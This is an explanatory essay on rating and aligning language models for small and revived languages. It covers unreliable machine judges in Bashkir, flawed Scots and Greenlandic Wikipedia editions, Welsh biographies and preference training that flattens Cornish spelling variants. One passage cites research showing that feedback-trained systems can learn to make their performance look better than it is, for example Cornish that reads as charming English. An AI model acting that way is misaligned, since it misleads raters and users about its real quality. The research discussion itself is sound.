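Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, had six language models write texts in Bashkir, a Turkic language with official status in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan. Three native speakers scored 100 of the texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and language correctness, which roughly means how fluent the Bashkir was. Three machine judges scored them on the same criteria.

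The native speakers agreed with one another reasonably well. Arabov and Khaybullina compared the speakers' scores with the judges' using Spearman's correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the texts in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and only 0.16 for language correctness, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). A larger sample might reveal a weak relationship, but a weak one would be little help to a developer who needs to know whether a sentence is good Bashkir.

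The judges also gave most of the models similar scores. Their averages ran from 1.89 to 2.89, whereas the native speakers' ran from 1.16 to 3.82. On language correctness, the judges ranked two models in the opposite order from the native speakers. They gave an average of 2.66 to GPT-2 base, a small, old model, and 2.56 to YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a newer one trained partly on Russian. The native speakers gave GPT-2 base 2.33 and the Yandex model 3.82, so a developer who trusted the judges on this criterion would have chosen the model that wrote much worse Bashkir.

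Comparing texts in pairs, as preference training does, didn't solve the problem. The judges preferred Mistral-7B's texts in 53 per cent of its comparisons and the Yandex model's texts in 44 per cent of its comparisons, although native speakers rated the Yandex model higher on all three criteria. Many of the other comparisons were ties. Arabov and Khaybullina suggest that the judges may have favoured longer texts, but didn't test this.

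All three judges were small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and were trained mostly in Russian and English. Larger models would probably do better. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) used GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, to rate language-tutoring answers in ten African languages, and compared its scores with native speakers' on 100 samples. The scores were fairly close on coherence and naturalness. On linguistic accuracy and teaching quality, GPT-5.2 scored the answers noticeably lower than the speakers did, and the differences were larger in some languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu.

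An older study of GPT-4 in nine languages found an error in the opposite direction. Where people's opinions differed, GPT-4 tended to give high scores, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. The direction of a judge's bias seems to depend on the model, the language and the question, so a developer can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

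Machine judges also tend to overrate text they wrote themselves. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that this matters most where few models cover a language. If only one or two models can write passable Cornish, the model that wrote the blessing may well also judge it.

The survey recommends comparing a machine judge's judgments with people's on at least a small sample in the language itself. The Bashkir comparison used three native speakers and 100 texts, and Cornish or Livonian speakers could probably manage something similar. Almost all of them would be new speakers, though, so a judge that agreed with them might share their mistakes.

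### Two encyclopedias with few speakers among their editors

Non-speakers can also affect a model before anyone rates its answers, by writing the text it learns from. Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, is one of the main sources of text in small languages, and two of its editions show how this happens.

Scots is a Germanic language of Lowland Scotland and a close relative of English. In August 2020, a Reddit user discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written much of Scots Wikipedia. *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem* (Rivero, 2020) reports that the teenager wrote English in a put-on Scottish accent and ignored Scots grammar and vocabulary, apparently in the sincere belief that this was Scots. *The hijacking of the Scots language* (Wordsworth, 2020) quotes an entry on the Catholic Church that includes "It is lead bi the Pape". This is an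 English sentence with "by" and "Pope" respelled, and "lead" is a common English misspelling of "led", but an outsider may take it for Scots.

Sources disagree about how much of the site the teenager wrote. Rivero says most of it, while Wordsworth gives "a fifth or even a half" of 60,000 entries. ArtsJournal's *US Teen Wrote 20,000 Wikipedia Entries In a Language They Don’t Speak* (2020) quotes 49 per cent, which would be about 29,000 of the 60,000, but the 20,000 in its headline would be a third.

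The estimates probably differ partly because people counted at different times. Slashdot's *Most of Scottish Wikipedia Written By American in Mangled English* (2020) relays the Reddit user's count, which was well over a third in 2018, when the teenager stopped keeping a public tally. People may also have counted different things. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) reports that the teenager had created or edited half of the articles, and someone can edit an article without writing much of it. A share between a third and a half seems most likely.

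The teenager had been writing bad Scots on the site since the age of 12 and had become an administrator, which put them among the people best placed to catch such errors. Scots speakers organised quickly after the story came out. By 27 August, 74 people had joined a Facebook group for editors, and they planned to start rewriting articles together on 30 August.

On Greenlandic Wikipedia, by contrast, machines produced much of the bad text. Jacob Judah reported in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) that when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took over the site, he found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost every article. One machine-translated article listed Canada's population as 41.

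On 12 September 2025, the Wikimedia Language Committee, which decides whether language editions open and close, accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. In its decision, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee noted that Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. People had filled the site with frequently nonsensical output from experimental translation programs and, later, tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator had to find and delete it. The committee also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland, and concluded that the site risked harming the language.

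Greenlandic has about two thousand times as many speakers as Livonian, so having many speakers doesn't protect a website if almost none of them edit it. Conversely, a small group of careful editors may be enough. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran automatic quality checks on every Wikipedia edition except the English one. Their top tier included 113 editions in languages with very little data, which they take as a sign that dedicated people look after those editions. But the checks covered only text in the wrong script and repeated articles, so a top-tier edition could still contain bad grammar.

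### From a bad page to a model's answer

Suppose someone translates an English article into a small language with a poor translation program and posts the result on that language's Wikipedia. A developer then downloads the whole edition as training text. If the language has 1,000 good pages online and people have added 500 bad translations, a third of its pages are bad. The same 500 pages would make almost no difference in English, which has millions of others.

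A model trained on this text learns its bad grammar and invented words. A user then asks the model for an article in the language and posts the result, which the next developer downloads for training. David Yarowsky, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Rivero that training translation systems on the output of translation systems reinforces their failings "like an echo chamber".

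Wikipedia also affects which other pages a model learns from. Tatariya and colleagues describe a widely used program that sorts web pages by language and was trained on text from Wikipedia. If its Scots training pages were mostly written in a put-on accent, it may accept more pages like them and reject real Scots. Some developers also use Wikipedia as their standard of good writing and keep web pages that resemble it. Sorting by language was already poor for small languages. *Lost in Translation* (2023) reports that, for many of them, around 95 per cent of the web text labelled as the language was in a different one.

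Bad Wikipedia pages can also make a bad model score well on tests. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, told Rivero that developers often test models against Wikipedia data. A model that had learned the teenager's Scots would do well on a test taken from the teenager's articles.

There is good evidence for most of the steps, but less for the whole loop. Rivero reported that models could be basing their understanding of Scots on the false version, but didn't name one that did. The survey of Germanic languages is similarly cautious, and advises researchers to take quality into account if their data or tools come from Scots Wikipedia before the clean-up that began in autumn 2020. The date matters because rewriting a web page doesn't change copies that developers have already downloaded. The same applies to Greenlandic, and the committee also moved the remaining articles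 to the Incubator, another Wikimedia site, for possible future use, so some of the bad text may still be available.

Developers can remove some bad text automatically. Tatariya and colleagues first deleted characters from Wikipedia that didn't belong to a language's official script. Most of those characters were in low-resource or extinct languages, such as Cree, Cherokee and Gothic. They then removed identical and nearly identical articles. Together, these steps removed 29 per cent of articles and 12 per cent of characters. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60 per cent of its articles as exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". The Cebuano edition, from the Philippines, lost about 80 per cent of its 6.1 million articles as near-copies, because a bot had written most of them.

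Models trained on the remaining text mostly did as well as models trained on everything, or better, and the gains were largest for the worst editions. This is useful for small languages, where developers may be reluctant to discard any text. But Tatariya and colleagues point out that checking the script can't detect English in an edition that uses the Latin alphabet. Such a check would also miss bad Cornish or Scots like the teenager's. They add that people are still needed to judge translated text, especially in low-resource languages.

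A rater who doesn't speak Scots might well prefer put-on Scots like the teenager's to real Scots, because it is easier to read and looks as Scottish as the rater expects. Preference training could then strengthen the mistakes the model had picked up from its training text.

### A thousand corrected drafts in Welsh

*Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* (Evans, 2026) describes how the National Library of Wales used ChatGPT to help write about 1,000 biographies of people in film, television and music for Welsh Wikipedia. Welsh Wikipedia had 29 active editors, compared with nearly 39,000 for English Wikipedia. It is the most visited Welsh-language website, and the library expects its text to affect how well future models write Welsh.

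The library limited how much ChatGPT had to write. Dates, birthplaces and lists of films came from Wikidata, and the library put the key facts into standard Welsh sentences. ChatGPT added only a summary of 100 to 150 words, based on the English Wikipedia article. Its Welsh was sometimes poor when it summarised straight into Welsh, but the results improved greatly when it wrote the summary first and then translated it separately.

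The library then had every summary proofread, and almost all needed small corrections. Very few had factual errors, and Evans found no invented information. Most of the problems were in the translation. For instance, ChatGPT often translated "silent films" as *ffilmau tawel*, or "quiet films". It repeated some mistakes across articles, so the library could correct many of them in bulk.

Next, the library published a few sample articles and asked Welsh Wikipedia's editors to review them. The editors found more grammatical errors and some inconsistent terms. The library fixed these and published the rest only after the editors agreed. Evans estimates that the whole process took a fraction of the time needed to write the articles from scratch.

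This is one organisation's account of its own project, and it doesn't include an independent check of the finished articles. The corrections dealt with facts and language, but much of the content still came from English. The library chose people who had an English article but no Welsh one, and ChatGPT summarised what English-speaking editors had thought worth saying about them. A model trained on these biographies would learn better Welsh than it would from unchecked translations, but it wouldn't necessarily learn which people Welsh speakers would have chosen to write about.

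Welsh also has far more speakers than Cornish or Livonian, so the library could draw on editors who would notice an error like "quiet film". A smaller language might have only one person able and willing to check. The administrator of Greenlandic Wikipedia was in roughly that position, and had to look for errors after other people had published them.

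## Whether feedback from non-speakers counts as alignment

Suppose a developer collects ratings of Cornish wedding blessings from learners, from Cornish people who read the blessings in English, and from a machine judge. After training on the ratings, the developer announces that the chatbot is aligned with the Cornish-speaking community. A sceptic could reply with a short argument:

1. To align a model with a group, a developer needs evidence of what the group endorses.
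2. A rating is evidence of this only if the rater understood the answer.
3. People who don't speak a language don't understand answers written in it.
4. So training on their ratings doesn't align the model with the group.

Each premise is partly right but too strong. The corrected premises support the narrower conclusion that non-speakers' ratings can align a model only on the features of an answer those raters can notice.

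### Whether alignment needs evidence

A model could match a group's values by luck. If Cornish speakers happen to like the same blessings as the people who rated English answers, the chatbot already suits them, though the developer has no grounds for saying so. The sceptic can accept this, because the developer still needed evidence for its announcement.

A more serious objection is that ratings don't always serve as evidence. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In "extension", they apply the developer's own preferences to more cases than the developer has time to judge. For example, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" in an early project, and they used 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. In "evidence", raters inform the developer about facts or about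 a community's views. In "authority", they make a decision that the developer has a reason to follow because of who the raters are.

If the descendants of a language's speakers vote that a chatbot shouldn't tell winter stories in summer, they are making a rule, so the developer doesn't need to ask whether the vote accurately measured an opinion they already held. Coyne thinks raters have the authority to make such rules only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. Hiring whoever answers an advertisement would meet neither condition. With thirty Livonian speakers, the developer could invite all of them instead of taking a sample.

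People with the authority to make a decision don't need evidence to justify it, but they do need to understand what they are deciding. Descendants can understand a rule about winter stories when it is written in English. Someone who can't read Cornish can still pick one of two Cornish texts, but the choice doesn't reflect a judgment about either text.

### What a rating measures

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. Their approval correctly showed that they wanted the ball grasped, but it trained the hand to do something else.

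Lang and Forré express this as a sum over the features of whatever the person is rating:

rating = sum of (how strongly the rater believes a feature is present × how much the rater values it)

To find what the answer is really worth to the rater, we would replace the believed strengths with the true ones.

In an example with invented numbers, a descendant who cannot read the language values warmth at 2 and a respectful form of address at 3. Blessing A is warm but uses the familiar "you", while blessing B is cooler but uses the respectful one. If she could read both, she would rate A at 2 and B at 3. In English translation both say "you", so she sees no difference in respect, rates A at 2 and B at 0, and chooses A. Training on her choice moves the model away from the blessing she would have preferred in the original language.

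Her ratings would be the same if she valued respectful address at 30, or not at all. Asking her to rate a thousand more translations wouldn't help, because the difference never appears in them. Lang and Forré call what remains unknown "ambiguity". Roughly, it disappears when the rater sees examples that vary in enough ways to separate each feature from the others.

An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), reached a similar result for raters who see only part of what a system does. It also proved that, under some conditions, training on their feedback always produces a system that makes its performance look better than it is, overdoes things to impress them, or both. The proofs don't cover translation, but a model trained on ratings of translated text could plausibly learn to write Cornish that translates into charming English, even if the Cornish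 is poor.

The sceptic's second premise is therefore too broad. The descendant didn't understand the blessing, but her rating is still good evidence about warmth. Lang and Forré suggest that if a developer knows what a rater believed, the developer can attribute the feedback to that belief. A rater's beliefs are often hard to know, but here the developer has the exact translation she read. The developer could use her ratings to train the model on warmth and ask someone else about forms of address.

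### How much non-speakers understand

The third premise treats understanding as all or nothing. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) used seven human judges for Fongbe, a language of Benin, and six of them were native speakers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their own speaking at 4.57 on average, their reading at 3.00 and their writing at 2.00, since few people learn to read Fongbe at school. Some of them might judge a chatbot's answer better if they heard it read aloud. A scholar of Hittite, by contrast, reads the language better than they speak it.

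Many descendants know fragments of a language. In *Waving a Tattered Banner?*, a paper about reviving Aboriginal languages in Australia, Jolly (1995) criticises the assumption that this partial knowledge is a kind of failure. People use these fragments with close relatives, and the fragments matter to them. A woman who knows forty words may be an excellent judge of those forty, including what her grandmother called her and how the family greeted mourners. Learners know more, and in Yoo and colleagues' tests they came fairly close to native speakers on simple labelling tasks.

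So non-speakers often understand enough to judge some aspects of an answer. But the sceptic's argument also leaves out the requirement that a rater's judgments reflect what the group endorses. A rater can understand every word of an answer without knowing whether the group would endorse it.

### Four raters and a funeral notice

Suppose a chatbot drafts a funeral notice that names the dead man, in a language with only a few elderly speakers. Some communities restrict the use of a dead person's name. Haviland (1997), in *Owners versus Bubu Gujin*, mentions that a Queensland land tribunal had to allow for such restrictions among Aboriginal witnesses, even though the case depended on their family trees.

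Whether someone can judge the notice depends on both their competence in the language and their standing to have a say in its use.

| Rater | Competence | Standing | Can answer | Can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent elder | Yes | Yes | Is the wording correct and respectful? What does custom say about the name? | What do other families want? |
| Descendant who doesn't speak the language | No | Yes | Does our family want the name used? Should a chatbot write these notices? | Is the wording respectful? |
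| Fluent outside scholar | Yes | No | Does the wording match known usage? | Should the family allow the name? |
| Machine judge or untrained crowdworker | No | No | Do the date and place match the request? | Is the wording correct, or permitted? |

At Hopevale, the Aboriginal community in Queensland where Haviland worked, it was ordinary to have standing in a language without being able to speak it. Fluent native speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, the local language, would say that their own language was a different one, such as Kuku Yalanji, and then admit that they couldn't speak that language. Haviland quotes two other researchers' view that language there is "owned and not merely spoken". People regarded the ability to speak a language, by contrast, as something anyone might pick up. Jolly also reports that Aboriginal people may own languages that neither they nor their close relatives speak.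 Both accounts date from the 1990s, and people in Cornwall or Latvia may see the matter differently.

A person can also have standing for some acts and not others. A post on PARADISEC's website says that in the Aboriginal societies its writer knows, people have an unquestioned right to speak their parents' languages. The writer sees no reason why communities couldn't require outsiders to ask permission. On that view, a descendant might be entitled to write a funeral notice in the language while a foreign company had no right to offer a chatbot that writes such notices.

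In Zhao and colleagues' workshops in Hawai'i, one teacher described reading an old newspaper that was entirely in Hawaiian but told its readers that surfing was bad. A scholar could use the newspaper to check a chatbot's grammar, but it would be poor evidence that Hawaiians disapproved of surfing.

A machine judge has neither competence nor standing. Arabov and Khaybullina found that such judges' fluency scores in Bashkir barely tracked those of native speakers. A machine can still apply a rule that somebody else wrote. If the elders decide that no notice may name a person who died within the past year, a machine could check every draft. Coyne points out that a model applying principles written by an outside body extends that body's judgement. The machine then needs no standing of its own, though it must recognise the dead person's name when grammar changes its ending.

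Coyne recommends dividing ratings by question and choosing suitable raters for each. People with relevant knowledge would judge facts, the community would supply evidence about what is offensive, and a representative group would decide politically controversial matters. Coyne leaves general style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, mostly to developers, partly because they own their models. That reason is weaker where a community claims to own the language. But Coyne also says that the community's standards determine whether a tone is culturally appropriate, and those standards would presumably cover forms of address.

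### Judging content in translation

A developer could try splitting the work between raters who have standing and raters who know the language. Descendants would read each answer in English and judge its content, while learners or scholars would read the original and judge its form. This should work well for checking whether a blessing mentions God, or whether a history of the language blames its speakers for losing it, because a translation would preserve both.

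Feedback from non-speakers works badly when a value is expressed through the choice of word. Hindi, for example, has different words for a mother's mother and a father's mother. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations to relatives in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Even when the prompt spelled out the relationship, the models used an accepted word only 24 to 72 per cent of the time. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, addressed a mother's mother as *dadiji*, the word for a father's mother.

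If that invitation went through the divided review, the descendant would read "Dear Grandmother" and approve it. The language checker would also approve it, because the word is spelled correctly and the sentence is grammatical. Both would have done their jobs, but the invitation would still address the bride's grandmother as if she belonged to the other side of the family.

Showing the checker the original request would catch this mistake. This kind of mistake is probably common, because about half of the failed messages in Pardasani and Singh's test contained a different kinship word from their list. Their figures are approximate, since a program looked for exact spellings and would have rejected valid regional forms. But the languages they tested have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers, and models are likely to do worse in a language with little text.

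Some kinship words also depend on who is speaking. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) gives the example of Ewe, a West African language in which a man and a woman use different words for their grandchild, and notes that most languages have no concise way to express the difference. A chatbot writing a grandmother's letter in Ewe could use the grandfather's word, and the English translation would not show the mistake.

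Translation can add meaning as well as lose it. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) warns that if the original uses a broad word for a relative and the translator chooses a narrower one, the translation may express something the writer never intended. A descendant might then reject a good answer because of a detail the translator added.

Ceremonial words are even harder. In *Steady as she goes*, Merlan relays the linguist Ken Hale's account of Damin, a ritual language of the Lardil people of Mornington Island in northern Australia. Damin expresses the meanings of ordinary Lardil with far fewer words and reverses some of those meanings, so a speaker might say "down below" to mean "up above". Its last fluent user had died by the early 1990s.

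Suppose a chatbot put a word from Damin, a ritual register of Lardil, into an ordinary greeting. A good translator would give the word's meaning in plain English. A Lardil descendant would be entitled to decide whether the chatbot may use the word, but wouldn't know from the translation that it came from a ritual. A scholar might recognise the word but would have no right to make that decision.

The developer could add notes to the translation, such as "this word means a father's mother" or "this word appears only in records of ceremonies". That would fix many cases, including the invitation. But whoever writes the notes decides what the descendant gets to consider, and may not know what to look for. In one of Zhao and colleagues' workshops, teachers who looked at AI images misrepresenting the *ʻohe kāpala*, a bamboo stamp used to decorate clothing, said they had never heard of the stamp.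 For restricted words, a note might reveal something the reader isn't supposed to know.

All this assumes a competent translator. *ELR-1000* (2025), a project on endangered languages of India, found that language models often behaved as "fluent fabricators" when translating these languages. In *Hire a Linguist!*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 dictionaries and grammar books for eight endangered or low-resource languages. Its average translation score rose from 0.5 to 10.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Newer models very probably do better, but fluent English would still hide their mistakes from a descendant who doesn't speak the language.

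Using one model to write and translate is especially risky. If the model has wrongly learned that *dadiji* means a mother's mother, it will misuse the word in the invitation and then translate it back as "mother's mother". Even a descendant who asked for detailed notes would see nothing wrong.

### Learners who learned from the model

Learners are a natural choice to check the form of an answer, but many of them may soon have learned partly from chatbots. Some Cornish teachers and learners already use chatbots to develop teaching methods. If a chatbot taught a class an invented plural, the students could prefer answers containing it when they rated the chatbot a year later, and the developer could take their ratings as confirmation that the plural was correct.

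Agreement among learners can be much stronger evidence if they learned independently than if they relied on the same source. Suppose ten learners each have a 75 per cent chance of being right about which of two plurals is genuine, and all ten choose the same one. If they learned independently and the two plurals were equally likely to begin with, the odds that they are right are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten are repeating a chatbot that is right 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, even though the ratings are identical.

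Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a mathematical account of how such a loop can trap a group in a false belief. In their model, many people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps gathering evidence of their own and also listens to the AI, which learns from everyone's beliefs. People don't realise that the AI's opinion already includes theirs, so they count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The group never settles on the truth if

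(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving the other's belief as much credit as one's own.

With 100 people, the loop traps the group if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. With 30, both must be above about 0.18, and with five, above about 0.45. A smaller group is safer at the same level of trust. But learners with no teacher nearby may trust a chatbot far more than English speakers do, because they have little else to compare it with. They may also run out of new evidence, unlike the people in the model.

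In this simplified model, people talk only to the AI, never to one another. The model also assumes that there is a true answer. Whether a plural appears in medieval Cornish has a true answer, but which plural modern speakers should adopt may not. If learners simply come to like the chatbot's plural, they haven't made a mistake, but their ratings still can't show what they would have chosen without the chatbot.

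Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in records of real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after some new versions were released, but in some cases it increased over time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speakers are converging on models' vocabulary while models train on text that models wrote. This evidence comes mostly from major languages, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in a revived language.

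To restore independence, a developer needs evidence that the chatbot didn't influence. Old recordings and books are the safest source. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested translation from Manchu on 70 sentences from a textbook published in 1705. The developer has to keep such texts out of the training data, or the model may memorize them. For a language with only a few books, this leaves much less to train on. Old texts also can't settle how to say "website", or whether a modern couple would like a particular blessing.

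Where elders survive, they can check a random sample of the answers that learners approved. Suppose one approved answer in twenty contains a mistake that all the learners share. An elder who reads 60 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That might take an afternoon, whereas it would be unreasonable to ask three people to rate thousands of pairs. Cornish has no surviving elders who learned it before the revival, so the closest substitute would be speakers who learned it before chatbots existed.

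A developer can also look for signs that raters are repeating judgments they learned from the chatbot. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two varieties of Oshiwambo, a Namibian language, will draw its raters from about 40 volunteers who already support the project, which it describes as a biased sample. It proposes to measure agreement among the volunteers, first alone and then with any outside academic raters included. If learners of Cornish agreed closely with one another but not with people who had never used the chatbot, the developer should suspect that the chatbot had taught them to agree.

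### Whether imperfect feedback is better than none

A developer might accept all these problems but answer that, without feedback from learners and descendants, the chatbot will instead reflect preferences that people expressed in English. On this view, the sceptic is comparing imperfect feedback with an ideal that isn't available.

This reply is good when the feedback contains information that English ratings lack. Descendants who reject a cheerful account of how a school suppressed their language are telling the developer something new, even if they read it in translation. The reply also assumes that nobody better is available, which a developer can't claim without having looked for elders. Perlin, in The Dial, warns that developers bypass native speakers as "too hard to find" and use automated checks instead.

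But feedback from non-speakers can bring back the English preferences. Learners who grew up speaking English may prefer answers that sound like English, and a descendant who reads translations is partly judging English prose. The model's values stay much the same, but the developer can say that the community chose them. Coyne calls this kind of problem "misattribution" and compares it to laundering responsibility. If the funeral notice offends a family, the developer can point to the raters, even though it picked them, wrote their instructions and decided what they saw.

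The chatbot could instead decline to answer, or label its answer as provisional. Zhao and colleagues argue that the best result of checking an AI is sometimes a decision not to use it. The teachers in their workshops wanted help with local decisions, such as whether a lesson plan suited their class or whether to use AI at all, and seldom talked about improving chatbots in general.

Declining has drawbacks too. A learner with no teacher gets no blessing, and may turn to another chatbot that writes a worse one. A descendant could reasonably resent a foreign company for refusing her help with her own family's language. The developer also still faces the question of who has standing to decide, because somebody must choose which requests the chatbot declines.

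A specific label avoids some of these drawbacks. A learner gets almost no information from "This answer may contain errors". It would be more useful for the chatbot to explain that it used the polite "you", give the familiar form, and add that it found no record of which one couples prefer. The learner would then know there was a choice and could ask another Cornish speaker about it. In other cases the chatbot could ask a question before writing, such as whether the invitation is for the bride's maternal or paternal grandmother.

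The best response depends on the request. For a grammar exercise, learners' feedback and an occasional check against old texts are probably good enough. For a wedding blessing, a specific label seems better than silence or false confidence. If the words may belong to a ceremony, the chatbot should decline until people with standing have decided whether to share them, because adding a label wouldn't undo the disclosure.

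### Usefulness, consent and legitimacy

Feedback from non-speakers can also have benefits that fall short of alignment, such as making a chatbot more useful to learners. Learners know better than anyone whether an explanation helped them, and a developer can check by testing whether they remember the lesson a month later. But a chatbot can be useful to learners without doing anything for the community. Peter Jatbula, a fluent speaker of the Australian language Jawoyn, replied "Good for whitefellas, not for my family" when Merlan suggested that a record of the language would be useful for his children and family.

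Consent is another issue. A community can agree to a chatbot without reading every sentence it writes, just as a patient can agree to an operation without knowing how to perform it. But the community does need to know what the chatbot will do, which texts it learned from and how to stop it. Rating answers doesn't give people this information. A descendant of speakers who compares a hundred pairs of translated answers has given her opinion of those answers, but she hasn't agreed to let the developer release the model.

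The third is procedural legitimacy, which means that people have reason to accept a decision because of how it was made, even if they dislike the result. It requires that the people affected have a fair chance to take part and that the developer follow the outcome even when it is inconvenient. A community meeting held in English could legitimately decide that the chatbot should use the polite "you" with strangers. The chatbot might still get the verb wrong, and the people at the meeting would need someone who knows the language to tell them.

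## How a model makes one usage the correct one

Anyone who checks a chatbot's Cornish has to decide what counts as a mistake. Some speakers write the word for "house" as *chi* and others as *chei*. The official spelling accepts both, so a teacher who writes *chi* can accept *chei* from a pupil. A chatbot could write *chi* almost every time, even if four speakers in ten use *chei* and nobody decided to exclude it. Preference training alone is enough to cause this, although most measurements of the effect come from English.

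### Attested, accepted and approved

People use "correct" in at least three senses. A usage is attested if it occurs in the surviving records. It is accepted if current users write or say it without thinking it a mistake. It is approved if an authority, such as a language board or an examiner, allows it. The three senses mostly coincide in English, so people rarely need to say which they mean, but they often differ in a revived language.

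A Cornish word for "website" can't be attested, however many people use it. Some older words aren't attested either. Robert Morton Nance, whose Unified Cornish was the usual spelling for most of the twentieth century, filled gaps in the vocabulary with words modelled on Breton and Welsh. Learners who got these words from Nance's dictionary were using approved vocabulary that doesn't appear in any surviving medieval text.

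The records differ because they cover several centuries. Nance worked mainly from Middle Cornish, the language of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. In the 1980s, Richard Gendall preferred Late Cornish, from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, while Ken George kept the medieval base but respelled it to follow the sounds more closely. Davies-Deacon (2016) points out in *Orthographies and ideologies in revived Cornish* that supporters of all three main spellings of the late twentieth century called theirs authentic. Cornish has no unbroken line of native speakers who could decide which one was.

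The Standard Written Form of 2008 was meant to end the argument over Cornish spelling, at least for schools and public bodies. According to *Standardising Cornish*, government support came with a demand for measurable results, which put implicit pressure on the movement to find a single spelling. Six years of often heated debate followed before all sides made concessions.

The Standard Written Form (SWF) of Cornish accepts more than one spelling of some words. *SWF Specification* (Bock and Bruch, 2021) gives Middle, Late and Tudor Cornish equal standing. Where their pronunciations differ too much for one spelling, writers can choose between spellings, such as *penn* or *pedn* for "head" and *chi* or *chei* for "house". Writers who prefer the look of the old manuscripts can also use some spellings with a lower status, such as *coos* instead of *koos* for "wood". Examiners must accept these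 spellings, but public bodies don't use them in official documents and beginners' textbooks leave them out.

Even this generous standard leans towards Middle Cornish. Middle Cornish speakers pronounce *deun* ("let us go") and *den* ("person") differently, while Late Cornish speakers pronounce them the same. Bock and Bruch keep both spellings because a Late Cornish reader can work out the pronunciation from the Middle Cornish form, but a Middle Cornish reader can't work it out from the Late Cornish form. This is sensible, but it means Late Cornish speakers make more of the adjustments.

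Equal status has also been hard to maintain in practice, even without chatbots. *The orthography of revived Cornish as an attempt at pluricentricity* (2020) reports that more speakers use Middle Cornish forms, so Late Cornish ones have become less visible and many people believe they are subsidiary.

Most Cornish classes teach the Middle Cornish version of the standard, but by one count only 26 per cent of Cornish literature from 2009 to 2024 uses it, while 36 per cent uses Kernowek Standard, a rival spelling in which "house" is *chy*. Books in Kernowek Standard include a Bible, and scripture makes up much of the text that developers can find in small languages, so a chatbot might well learn a spelling that its users' teachers don't use.

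The Cornish organisation Kowethas Yeth Kernewek has responded by opening its publications to all of these spellings. Under its *Polici Orgrafow rag Dyllansow // Publication Orthographies Policy* (2026), it will consider works in any spelling that someone can proofread, and will mark the spelling clearly on the cover and inside. The organisation acknowledges in the policy that standardisation has made public signs and education easier. The policy covers only its publications, so its public communications can keep to one spelling.

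### Purism

Disputes like this can damage a revival. In *Purism vs. compromise in language revitalization and language revival*, Nancy Dorian (1994) collected cases in which resistance to loanwords and grammatical change hindered efforts to revitalize or revive a language. Among speakers of Nahuatl in Mexico, older people's strict standards could discourage younger ones who had no schooling in the language. In Ireland, educated revivalists cared about historical forms, while the remaining speakers cared about local idiom. For Cornish, Dorian described the problem as "rival authenticities".

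Dorian thought that structural compromise might improve a language's chances of survival. She cited a successful Irish-speaking community on Shaw's Road in Belfast, and English, which changed drastically through contact with other languages after the Norman Conquest and remained fully usable. These cases offer some support, but many other things affect whether a language survives, and English had far more speakers than Cornish.

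A chatbot could make purism worse if its developer had it correct learners' writing against old texts, because it would flag every loanword in far more writing than a person could correct. A chatbot that follows the majority of today's learners would avoid this, but that isn't a compromise in Dorian's sense. The people who agreed on the Standard Written Form traded concessions, with Late Cornish speakers getting *chei*, whereas preference training involves no such exchange.

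### How 60 per cent becomes 99

In preference training, a developer wants the model's answers to score highly but doesn't want the model to drift too far from the reference model, which is usually the version that existed before this stage. The usual aim is to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β (beta) determines how much that distance counts, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference to get higher scores.

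Say the reference model writes *chi* with probability q and *chei* otherwise, and the trained model writes *chi* with probability p. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the developer is maximising

p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂ − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting the slope with respect to p to zero gives the best value of p:

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

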